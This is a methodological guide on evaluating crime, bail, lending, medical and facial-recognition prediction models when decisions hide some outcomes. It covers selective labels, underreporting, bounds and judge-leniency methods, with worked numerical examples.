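*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) describes a similar pattern that University of Chicago researchers found when they built a model to predict crime in the city. Arrests rose with recorded crime in richer areas, but in poorer areas they fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers attributed that fall to stretched police resources going first to richer neighbourhoods. They trained their model on reports of violent and property crime, but conceded that those reports contain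 biases that "no amount of scrubbing or clever statistical controls can reliably erase".

### How crime can fall while records rise

Police presence can also change how much crime occurs. Einarsson and colleagues quote a 2018 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong evidence that hot-spot policing (concentrating officers on small, high-crime areas) reduces crime in the short term without simply pushing it into neighbouring streets. If patrols also increase the share of offences that are recorded, trials that measure recorded crime probably understate this reduction.

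The evidence for using software to choose the hotspots is less consistent. Einarsson and colleagues cite some studies in which software-directed patrols reduced crime more than ordinary hot-spot methods, and others that found no additional benefit. A 2021 study by Jabri found that such systems reduced serious violent and property crime but had unequal racial effects on arrests. The success of patrols at hotspots is also not a good argument for more searches there. Vomfell and Stewart report that most studies of stop and search, especially in Britain, found no reduction in crime.

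Suppose a police force doubles its patrols in an area, and offences of every kind fall by a fifth. The numbers below are hypothetical, although the first reporting rate for burglary matches the surveys.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences committed | 100 | 80 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Drug offences recorded | 10 | 16 |
| Burglaries committed | 100 | 80 |
| Share recorded | 53% | 55% |
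| Burglaries recorded | 53 | 44 |

Drug records rise by 60% although people commit fewer drug offences. Burglary records fall along with burglaries, because the extra patrols hardly change the share of victims who report. If offending falls by a fifth, records still rise whenever the share of offences recorded grows by more than a quarter. An evaluator who saw only the drug records would conclude that the patrols had failed, and a model trained on them would send even more officers.

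To tell a change in offending from a change in detection, the evaluator can compare measures that depend on the police to different degrees. The first step is to divide the records by whether each case began with a call from the public or an officer's own action. Many forces log this for every incident.

| What happened | Calls and victim surveys | Offences officers discovered |
|---|---|---|
| More offending, same patrols | Up | Up |
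| Same offending, more patrols | Flat or slightly up | Up |
| Less offending, more patrols | Down | Up or down |

Homicide counts are a useful additional check for a whole city or over several years, but homicides in a single neighbourhood are usually too rare. A rise from two one year to four the next may well be chance.

Evaluators can also compare the number of offences found per hour of patrol. If officers spend 300 hours in area A and find 30 drug offences, and spend 100 hours in area B and find 10, they find one every 10 hours in both areas. The evaluator would have little reason to think that A has more drug crime. This check assumes that officers search equally hard in both areas. It fails if they search people in A on weaker suspicion, and the West Midlands results suggest that officers differ a great deal in whom they search.

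### Victims in some places report less

Calls and victim reports are not a neutral measure either. In the surveys of 26 cities, the share of robberies that victims reported ranged from 44% to 65%. If the cities with the highest and lowest reporting rates had the same number of robberies, the first would still have 48% more reports. Reporting was also lower in the largest cities. After adjusting for differences between victims, Levitt estimated that a crime with a 50% chance of being reported in a small city would have about a 45% chance in a city of more than 250,000 people.

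People who distrust the police may not call them, so a map of emergency calls can make their neighbourhood look safer than it is. A model trained on those calls could leave them with too little protection, as a study of crime reporting in Bogotá illustrates. Replacing arrest data with call data can therefore take a neighbourhood from too many patrols to too few. The most direct way to measure underreporting is a local survey that asks victims whether they reported each crime.

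Without such a survey, an evaluator can still estimate how much of a gap in recorded crime could come from differences in reporting. Suppose one area has twice as many recorded burglaries per home as another. Across the 26 cities, victims reported between 46% and 58% of burglaries. If victims reported 58% in the first area and 46% in the second, the first would still have about 1.6 times as many burglaries per home. Reporting could vary more between neighbourhoods than between cities, so the evaluator should also calculate what difference would explain the whole gap. Victims in the first area would have to report twice as large a share of burglaries as victims in the second, which is possible but would need evidence. A twofold difference in detected drug possession is easier to explain, because it could result from twice as many searches.

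## Work out which outcomes were never observed

If an officer doesn't search someone, the police never learn whether that person was carrying drugs. Courts have a similar gap in their data on defendants jailed until trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome that an evaluator compares with a model's prediction, and in both examples only some cases have one.

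### The decision that hides the outcome

In the bail version, each case involves four things:

- *X*, the features that the model uses, such as the defendant's age and past arrests
- *U*, facts that the judge saw but the model doesn't have, such as whether relatives came to court
- *D*, the judge's decision, which is 1 for release and 0 for detention
- *Y*, the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant would reoffend when released, and which the court learns only if *D* = 1

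*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1). This is the chance that someone with features *X* reoffends, given that a judge chose to release them. A judge with a new defendant needs P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance for anyone with those features.

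Suppose 100 defendants have identical features, and relatives come to court for 50 of them. Judges release those 50, and five reoffend (10%). Of the 50 they detain, 20 would have reoffended (40%). A model trained on the released defendants will estimate the risk at 10%, although it is 25% across all 100. Collecting more cases from the same judges won't correct this.

Some defendants have almost no chance of release. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. A model's score for them is an extrapolation from other kinds of defendant, and a test on released defendants can't show whether that score is accurate.

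De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county could see whether a child later went into care only if a call worker had referred the case for investigation. The researchers simulated outcomes in which the workers were right about the calls they confidently rejected. A model trained on investigated calls did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the failure. With the real data, the model gave the confidently rejected calls fairly low scores, so the problem can be mild in practice.

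### A worked example from bail

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. Judges release 700, and 140 of them reoffend, so the observed rate is 20%. If none of the 300 detained defendants would have reoffended, the rate with everyone released would be 140 in 1,000, or 14%. If all 300 would have, the rate would be 440 in 1,000, or 44%. The data are consistent with any figure in between.

An evaluator can narrow the range only by assuming something about the detained defendants. If judges detain people who are at least as risky as those they release, the rate is between 20% and 44%. This assumption is plausible, but it takes for granted that the judges are good at their job, which is often part of what the evaluator wants to know.

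The same uncertainty affects a tool's error rates. Suppose the court tests a tool that flags high-risk defendants, with these results:

| | Released, reoffended | Released, did not reoffend | Detained, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 112 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 448 | 100 |

Among the released defendants, the tool wrongly flagged 112 of the 560 who did not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 20%. With detainees included, the rate could be as high as 41%, or (112 + 200) ÷ (560 + 200), if none of the 200 flagged detainees would have reoffended and the other 100 all would have. It could be as low as 17%, or 112 ÷ (560 + 100), if the tool was right about every detainee.

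| | Among released defendants | Lowest possible for all | Highest possible for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 20% | 14% | 44% |
| Share of defendants the tool gets wrong | 24% | 17% | 47% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 17% | 41% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool misses | 40% | 16% | 65% |

The extremes are unlikely, since the tool would have to be right or wrong about all 300 detainees. But reporting only the first column would make the results look more precise than the data allow.

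Some errors are harder to observe than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. When the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. A lender's accounts therefore show its bad loans but not the people harmed by being refused loans they would have repaid.

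How much is unknown also depends on the question. If the court followed the tool and released everyone it didn't flag, it would release 604 people, 504 whose outcomes it knows and 100 whom judges had detained. Between 56 and 156 of them would reoffend, or 9% to 26%. The outcomes of the other 200 detainees don't affect this range, because they would still be in jail. D'Amour makes the same point about lending, where the uncertainty is proportional to the share of applicants whom loan officers refused but the system would accept.

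When comparing two tools, an evaluator should make the same assumption about the missing outcomes for both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) does this in its method for comparing algorithms. Suppose a second tool flags the same detainees as the first but wrongly flags only 90 of the released defendants. Its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 14% to 38%, which overlaps with the first tool's range, but it is lower than the first tool's rate whatever the detainees would have done.

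### Comparing groups with different detention rates

Selective labels can make two groups look alike. Suppose judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 20% of those released reoffend, and the tool's observed false-positive rate is 20%. The tool flags half of the detainees in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 100 | 400 |
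| Observed reoffending rate | 20% | 20% |
| Possible rate if all were released | 18% to 28% | 12% to 52% |
| Observed false-positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Possible false-positive rate for all | 19% to 25% | 14% to 44% |

The tool could be much harsher on group B or somewhat easier on it. The uncertainty is greatest for the group that judges detain most often, usually the group an evaluator is most worried about. An evaluator therefore needs some evidence about the detainees to claim that the tool treats the groups equally.

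*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) defends the use of outcomes among released defendants on the grounds that a judge needs to know the probability of violence after release, and that re-arrest rates in this group estimate that probability. This is right if the tool is a second check on people a judge has already decided to release. If the court uses it on everyone, the released defendants are the wrong sample.

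The paper's main conclusion, that risk tools can't reliably identify the few defendants who will commit violence, is harder to overturn. If 3% of defendants would be violent, a flag has to be about 32 times as common among them as among the rest for half of the flagged defendants to be violent. At 6%, it has to be about 16 times as common, and the paper puts the ratio in practice at 2 to 6. Even a ratio of 6 would be enough only if about 14% of defendants would be violent. If 3% of released defendants are violent and judges detain 30% of all defendants, about 41% of the detainees would have to be violent for the overall rate to reach 14%. Judges who could already identify such a dangerous group would have little need for a tool. A conclusion can therefore hold despite selective labels, and an evaluator can check whether it does by calculating how extreme the missing outcomes would have to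 be to reverse it.

### When a missing outcome becomes a "no"

Unlike a court, which can list the defendants it detained, a police force has no list of the offences it never discovered. A street with an unseen drug deal looks the same in police data as a street without one, so the data wrongly count the missing outcome as no offence.

*Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* sets up crime prediction with one record per driver, including whether an officer searched the driver and whether the data show a crime. A "no crime" entry is evidence of innocence only if the officer searched the driver, because otherwise nobody checked for a crime.

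Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give a formula for this kind of error in medicine:

recorded outcome = true outcome × tested

Here "tested" is 1 if the patient had a test and 0 otherwise, so an untested patient always counts as healthy. In the bail example, the same rule would count all 300 detainees as people who would not have reoffended, which gives a rate of 14%. Anyone who records missing outcomes as negative is therefore choosing the lowest possible rate without saying so.

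Many sepsis prediction models rely on definitions of sepsis that require a laboratory test, so patients who didn't have the test are labeled negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), by Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, explains how this can make under-tested groups look healthier than they are. Its examples of unequal testing include lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and bias in heart examinations for women.

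These false negatives also distort the evaluation, because they make some of a model's correct predictions count as errors. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have an illness, and doctors test 80 of them in group A but only 50 in group B. A perfect model flags all 200. According to the records, 20% of its flags in group A and 50% in group B are false positives. A worse model that missed the 70 untested patients would get a perfect score. Similarly, a crime-prediction tool that correctly flags a street with undiscovered crime will seem to have made a mistake.

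The first step is to relabel as missing any outcomes that were recorded as negative only because nobody checked. Hospitals can often do this because they record who had a test. Police data usually don't show whether an officer looked, so an evaluator would have to work that out from patrol logs, vehicle locations or search records. The evaluator then has a problem like the one in bail, where the missing outcomes leave a range of possible answers. Chang and Wiens warn that using only the tested patients discards much of the data, and that a model trained on them may not work for untested patients.

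### Unseen misses and unchecked alerts

A live facial recognition system has both problems. If someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert, the log has no record of them, and the software treats them like any other passer-by. The National Physical Laboratory and Cambridge teams could count these misses only because they had sent volunteers past the cameras.

Essex cameras raised 173 alerts between April and July 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). If all 173 were correct and the system identifies 89% of the wanted people who pass, as in the laboratory's test, it missed about 20. If it identifies 50.7%, as in the Cambridge test, it missed about 170, but the log would look the same.

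Essex Police plan to monitor fairness by reviewing positive alerts and their outcomes. Like the force's earlier review, this can't show whether the system misses people in some groups more often than others. Rerunning footage at a lower threshold, as the force did at Southend, would reveal some of the people the system missed, but not those who also scored below the lower threshold.

False alerts are easier to find, but someone still has to check whether an alert was false. In Essex, officers intervened after 143 of the 173 alerts and made 57 arrests, with no reported false positives. If nobody confirmed the identities of the people in the other 30 alerts, up to 17% of all the alerts could have been false.

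An earlier trial shows how much can depend on unresolved alerts. Fussey and Murray observed six deployments and analysed 42 alerts (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, 2019). Officers judged 16 alerts not credible and let those people pass. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 alerts were wrong and eight were right.

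Among the people stopped, 36% of alerts were correct. Among all 42 alerts, the share could be anywhere from 19%, if every unresolved alert was wrong, to 67%, if every one was right. Fussey and Murray report that 19% were "verifiably correct", which accurately describes the bottom of the range. If the officers were right about the 16 alerts they dismissed, the range shrinks to between 19% and 29%. The officers trusted the alerts they acted on too much, since more than half turned out to be wrong, but this is little evidence of how often they dismissed a correct one.

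The software has improved much since 2019, but police still need to check whether each alert is correct. The Metropolitan Police count some errors that officers notice without a stop, including four of the ten in the BBC figures. But in the force's 2026 log, 1,050 alerts led to no action and only 17 are counted as false. If 5% of the no-action alerts were errors that nobody noticed, the true number of false alerts would be about 70. Unless officers confirmed each person's identity, the log can't rule this out.

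### Predicting heart attacks from ECGs

Selective labels can also make a model learn the opposite of the truth. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports signs of this in models that predict acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Doctors can confirm which arteries need treatment only by catheterisation, an invasive procedure that few patients have.

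Some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG. A doctor will usually send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with a high risk of disease, and a model whose only input is the ECG will learn this pattern.

In this hypothetical example, 10% of all patients have a hidden form of the disease, and another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG have a visible form. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among those with normal ECGs, they test half of the patients with the hidden disease and 5% of the healthy ones.

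| Share with the disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 40% (400 of 1,000) |
| Tested patients | 53% (50 of 95) | 40% (360 of 900) |
| Untested patients | 5.5% (50 of 905) | 40% (40 of 100) |

A model trained on the tested patients would rank a normal ECG as more dangerous than an abnormal one, which is correct for those patients but badly wrong for everyone else. In the researchers' simulations, this reversal occurred only with both selective testing and hidden disease.

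The real data came from an American hospital's emergency department. The researchers compared 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation with 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

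Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. For untested patients, nobody knew who had needed a stent, so the researchers checked who had a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days. On that measure, the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing. These patients matter for any tool meant to catch missed heart attacks because they had 8,362 visits followed by an adverse event, compared with 1,210 among catheterised patients.

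The drop reflects a change in both the patients and the outcome, so it doesn't measure the effect of selective testing alone. Adverse events can also have other causes, which makes them an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. A second experiment helps separate the two changes. The researchers trained models on ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. They then tested these models on the American patients.

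| Model trained to predict | Stent or bypass, catheterised | Adverse event, catheterised | Adverse event, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

For the model trained on any acute coronary syndrome, about two-thirds of the drop from 0.687 to 0.517 appears when the outcome changes while the patients stay the same. This split is rough, because treatment may have prevented some adverse events among the catheterised patients. The split still suggests that the headline comparison overstates how much performance depends on who had the test.

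The differences between the rows are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. The model trained on blocked arteries, which often show clearly on an ECG, did better among untested patients than among catheterised ones. The model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, ranked untested patients backwards. Adverse events followed 34.3% of the ECGs in its lowest-scoring tenth and 5.7% of those in its highest-scoring tenth. Unstable angina made up about 70% of the acute coronary syndrome cases in the Chongqing training data, which would explain why the model trained on the whole category was close to useless for untested patients.

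### Questions to ask of any dataset

An evaluator can find most of these problems before calculating any error rates, by asking the people who collected the data:

1. What had to happen before anyone could record the outcome? It may have been a release, a loan, a test, a search or an alert.
2. What share of cases in each group got that far? The larger the share that didn't, the wider the range of possible error rates.
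3. What do the data contain for the other cases? If they include thousands of unexamined cases and not one positive, someone has probably filled the blanks with "no".
4. What did the decision-maker know that the model doesn't? Doctors, judges and officers can often say what made them act when the recorded facts looked ordinary.
5. Which kinds of case always got the same decision? The data can't show how the model would perform on those that never have an outcome.
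6. Does another source cover the cases without an outcome? Death records, victim surveys and volunteers walking past a camera don't depend on the original decision.
7. Does the conclusion hold whatever the missing outcomes are? For the overall rate of an outcome, such as reoffending, the extremes are that the missing outcomes are all positive or all negative. For a false-positive rate or a miss rate, the extremes are that the model is right about every missing case or wrong about every one. To compare two groups, the evaluator should set each group's lowest possible rate against the other's highest. If the conclusion holds throughout, the gap doesn't matter for it. Otherwise the evaluator needs a defensible assumption or a way to use differences between decision-makers, such as the contraction method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed.

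## Recover error rates from partly observed outcomes

In the court example, the tool's false-positive rate could be anywhere from 17% to 41%, which is too wide a range for most decisions. To narrow it, an evaluator needs either more information about the 300 detainees or a defensible assumption about them.

Many courts use a rota to decide which judge hears which case. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because it is close to chance, although nobody designed it as an experiment. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, and both get the same mix of cases, the lenient judge's records show how many of the kind of defendants the strict judge detains would have behaved if released.

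### Let the model detain more people

*The Selective Labels Problem* tests its contraction method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In criminal justice, the evaluator starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the fewest missing outcomes. The evaluator then counts more of the people this judge released as detained, starting with those the model rates riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The last step is to compare how many of the people still counted as released reoffended with how many of those released by the stricter judge did.

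Suppose each judge hears 100 cases:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Reoffended | 22 | 14 | 11 |

The model detains 20 of the lenient judge's 90 releases, and 11 of those 20 had reoffended. That leaves 11 reoffenders among 70 people, compared with the strict judge's 14. The evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes for the model, because the lenient judge released all 90 people.

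The comparison is fair only if the two judges had similar defendants. If the lenient judge mostly heard shoplifting cases, the model would look good for that reason alone. An evaluator should check whether the judges' defendants had similar ages, charges and criminal records, and whether the result holds when starting from a different lenient judge. Contraction also needs a lot of cases. With 100 per judge, a difference of three reoffenders could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 per judge, a difference of 300 would not be.

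Even with enough cases, contraction tests the model only in combination with the lenient judge, who has already detained ten people. Suppose the model, choosing from all 100 defendants, would release four of those ten and detain four other people instead, one of whom had reoffended. Because we don't know whether the four it releases would reoffend, the total number of reoffenders could be anywhere from 10 to 14, and at 14 the model does no better than the strict judge. For the same reason, contraction can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does.

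### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model with judges in New York City. In simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the same name, failure to appear is the only legal basis for detaining people before trial in the city's non-felony cases.

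The figure for jailing is less certain than a pure contraction result would be. Achieving that figure would mean releasing some people whom judges had detained, so it partly depends on estimates of what those people would have done if released.

Another objection is that judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates. A judge might detain someone who would certainly come to court but has threatened a witness. That decision would look like a mistake under a model that predicts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, and found similar prediction errors when they used other measures of misconduct. That finding answers the objection for aims that appear in the records, such as preventing violent crime, but not for others, such as keeping a parent at home with a child.

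The study also simplified the decision by considering only release or detention, not whether to set bail or how much, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance notes. When a judge sets bail, release depends partly on whether the defendant can pay.

Rambachan later examined 758,027 pretrial decisions in the city. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that the decisions of at least 32% of judges were inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, which roughly means weighing the risks of release against the harms of jail coherently. This supports the view that many judges make prediction mistakes. The other judges may simply have different priorities from the model's. Judges can also override a model's advice, so its benefit in court could be much smaller than in a simulation, and measuring that benefit requires a trial of the model in court.

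### Extrapolate to a judge who releases everyone

A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing. No such judge exists, but an evaluator can plot each judge's release rate against the reoffending rate among the people they released, fit a line, and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

In the table, judges who release 70% of defendants have the same results as the court in the earlier example, and the tool again flags 39.6% of all defendants. The last row extends the trend.

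| Release rate | Released defendants who reoffended | Released defendants whom the tool flagged and who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 22% | 14% |
| 90% | 24% | 16% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 26% | 18% |

If 18% of all defendants are flagged and would reoffend, then 39.6 − 18 = 21.6% are flagged but would not reoffend. Since 74% of all defendants would not reoffend, the false-positive rate is 21.6 ÷ 74, or 29%, compared with 20% among the released defendants.

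*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applies this method to 268 New York City judges. A supervising judge there sets the judges' schedule, and a coordinator spreads cases across the open courtrooms, so police and lawyers would struggle to predict who will hear a case. The researchers extended the trend in three ways to estimate the share of defendants who would miss court or be rearrested if judges released everyone.

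| | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 6.2 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 7.5 points |
| Local line, based mainly on the most lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 9.0 points |
| No extrapolation | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% | Unknown |

The three estimates for each group are much closer together than the limits in the last row. But the difference between the groups, which matters most for fairness, is about 45% larger with the local line than with the straight line.

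Arnold and colleagues used these estimates to measure discrimination by the judges. Within the same court and period, judges released White defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the difference is 4.2 points with the local line and 5.4 points with either of the others. If the White risk is 34.6%, the Black risk would have to be 51.6% for this remaining difference to disappear, and that 17-point gap is nearly twice the largest estimate. The evidence that the judges discriminated is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact amount.

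The method assumes that the trend continues up to 100%. One way to test this is to extrapolate a quantity already known for everyone. Arnold and colleagues calculated a predicted misconduct rate from recorded facts, such as past arrests, that they also had for detainees. They extrapolated this rate from the released defendants alone and compared the result with its true average across all defendants. With the local line, the 95% confidence interval included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for White defendants. A large miss would be a strong warning that the assumption is wrong.

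The evaluator should also worry if different curves produce very different estimates, or if no judge releases more than about 80% of defendants. A safer option is to calculate bounds from the most lenient judges without extending the trend. In New York, bounds based on a release rate of 80% put the discrimination between 2 and 9 points, and bounds based on a rate of 90% put it between 4 and 7.

The assignment of cases also needs checking. In New York, defendants' recorded characteristics did not significantly predict whether they got a lenient judge, although the result was closer to significance for Black defendants (*p* = 0.10) than for White defendants (*p* = 0.30).

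Researchers can evaluate risk tools the same way. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) found that both a sophisticated model and a simple one discriminated against Black defendants, although neither used race as an input. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimated that a conventional tool gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of White defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

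Correcting the tool for missing outcomes reduced its mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions are from outcomes, by about 12.5%, but hardly changed the racial difference in scores. To remove that difference, the researchers had to adjust the inputs. For example, Black defendants had more prior felony convictions than White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted tool was still 12.1% better than the conventional one, but it may face a legal challenge in the United States because the adjustment explicitly uses race.

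Extrapolation fills in missing outcomes but doesn't correct biased ones, such as rearrests that partly reflect where police patrol.

### Limit how different the missing cases can be

Lenders and hospitals often have no rota. Their evaluators can instead assume a limit on how much the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones, and see how the results change as they relax that limit. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) provide a general method for this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. The limit applies to people with the same recorded characteristics, so it covers only differences related to information that the decision-maker had but the data don't include.

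*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets the limit in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a limit Γ (gamma), the odds for a missing case must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for a similar observed case. If half of the observed cases reoffended and Γ is 2, the rate among similar missing cases must be between one-third and two-thirds.

The next table applies this to the court example, treating the tool's flag as the only recorded characteristic. Among released defendants, 43% of those the tool flagged reoffended, compared with 11% of the rest.

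| Limit | Reoffending rate for all | False-positive rate for all |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 | 24% | 30% |
| Γ = 2 | 20% to 28% | 26% to 33% |
| Γ = 4 | 17% to 32% | 23% to 35% |
| No limit | 14% to 44% | 17% to 41% |

Setting Γ to 1 assumes that detainees are no riskier than released defendants with the same flag. Even then, the corrected false-positive rate is 30%, not the observed 20%, because judges detained about half of the people the tool flagged but a sixth of the others. An evaluator can make this part of the correction without guessing what the judges knew.

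The evaluator can also find the value of Γ at which a conclusion would change. If the court won't accept a false-positive rate above one in three, the tool passes as long as Γ is below about 2.3. Whether Γ is that low depends on how much judges learn at a hearing. In the earlier example of defendants with relatives in court, 10% of those released and 40% of those detained would have reoffended, which gives a Γ of 6. If this court's judges learn that much, the tool may fail.

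Rambachan and colleagues call the tipping point the "breakdown" level, and illustrate it with personal loans at a large Australian bank. In the recorded cases alone, a credit score appears more accurate for higher-income applicants. They calculate how different the missing cases would have to be from the recorded ones for this disparity to disappear, so that the bank can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

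Other data can help set the limit. A lender may know whether rejected applicants defaulted on a different loan, and a hospital may know whether untested patients later became ill. If these proxies suggest a larger difference than the limit allows, the limit is too tight. But proxies can be misleading, since someone who repays a small credit card bill may still default on a mortgage.

Liu and colleagues show how to test whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available, whatever the missing outcomes are. If it could not, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by whether both groups get positive decisions equally often, which an organisation can check from its own decisions without knowing the outcomes. The result could matter under US employment law, where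 a selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's legitimate interests. But the method is new, and they are still working on software and real applications.

Mansouri's method covers a model's largest errors, which an average can hide. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of applicants, and half of that quarter repaid. One model predicts that everyone will repay and another that nobody will, so each is wrong in half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would have repaid, then among the half of applicants each model predicts worst, the first model is wrong for 25% and the second for 100%. If none of them would have repaid, these results are reversed. The lender's records are the same either way, so more data of the same kind won't show which model is safer.

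### Use the decisions on which experts agree

The methods above struggle when no decision-maker ever acts on a certain kind of case. Reweighting the observed cases doesn't help either, because none of them are of that kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using expert consistency to fill the gap. If almost any expert would make the same decision about a case, their method treats that decision as evidence of the outcome.

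They tried this on the Allegheny County hotline data, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children and more than 800 recorded variables. The outcome for investigated calls was whether the child went into care within 730 days. An evaluator predicts the call workers' decisions, finds the calls that nearly all workers would reject, and records those children as not needing care. The evaluator can then train and test a model on these cases together with the investigated ones.

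The method depends on experts being right when they agree. Suppose workers reject all 200 calls of a certain kind, but 20 of the children are being harmed. The procedure records all 200 as safe, so it counts 20 false positives for a model that flags those children and no errors for a model that flags none.

If the experts share a prejudice, the procedure copies it into the answers it treats as correct. In policing, it would mostly copy leniency, because the records already contain the results for people whom officers always search. If officers never search people in expensive cars, the procedure would record all of those people as innocent, making the group look safer without any evidence.

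Experts may also agree for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a family with a history of substance abuse, for whom a home visit may be sensible even if the child is unlikely to go into care. The paper also extends the method to cases that only one expert assessed and that managers did not assign at random. Consistency has to be estimated there, and two workers who seem to agree may just handle different kinds of calls.

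If hospitals or schools later report harm to many of the children in the calls that workers rejected, the method is failing, because the agreed decisions are not good substitutes for outcomes. The evaluator should compare these reports by group, since workers could be right about one group and wrong about another.

Doctors' guesses can also stand in for missing outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and then nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard measures for patients whose outcomes are certain, and experts' guesses for the rest. Reporting the two sets of results separately is wise, because a model can match the guesses by underestimating patients' chances of recovery as much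 as the doctors do.

Using another model to fill in the missing outcomes is even riskier. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the error this adds to a group's estimated repayment rate is the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the average prediction error among them. Suppose 73% of group A and 70% of group B would repay. A lender rejects 20% of A and 50% of B, and the model overestimates repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. This adds two points to A's rate and five to B's, so both appear to be 75% and the real three-point difference is hidden.

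### Use what is known about the whole population

Sometimes an evaluator knows the total number of cases but not which people they are. For example, a disease registry may show that 8% of a hospital's patients have an illness. If doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients and find 60 cases, about 20 of the 700 untested patients must also be ill. The evaluator can then tell, without further testing, that a model predicting 200 cases among those 700 predicts far too many.

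Knowing how doctors choose patients to test can narrow the possibilities further. If a guideline recommends a test for everyone over 50, for instance, the higher testing rate above that age doesn't mean that doctors saw something alarming in each patient.

These constraints are sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate. If the true rate at this hospital is 10% instead of 8%, about 40 untested patients are ill, twice the original estimate. A national rate may differ by more than that from the rate at a hospital with unusually old or poor patients. In policing, local victim surveys could provide similar totals for burglary, but drug offences rarely have a victim to survey.

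### Check some cases at random

Random checks need the fewest assumptions. If an organisation picks enough cases at random and finds out the outcome of each, the results will be close to those for all cases, regardless of what earlier decision-makers knew.

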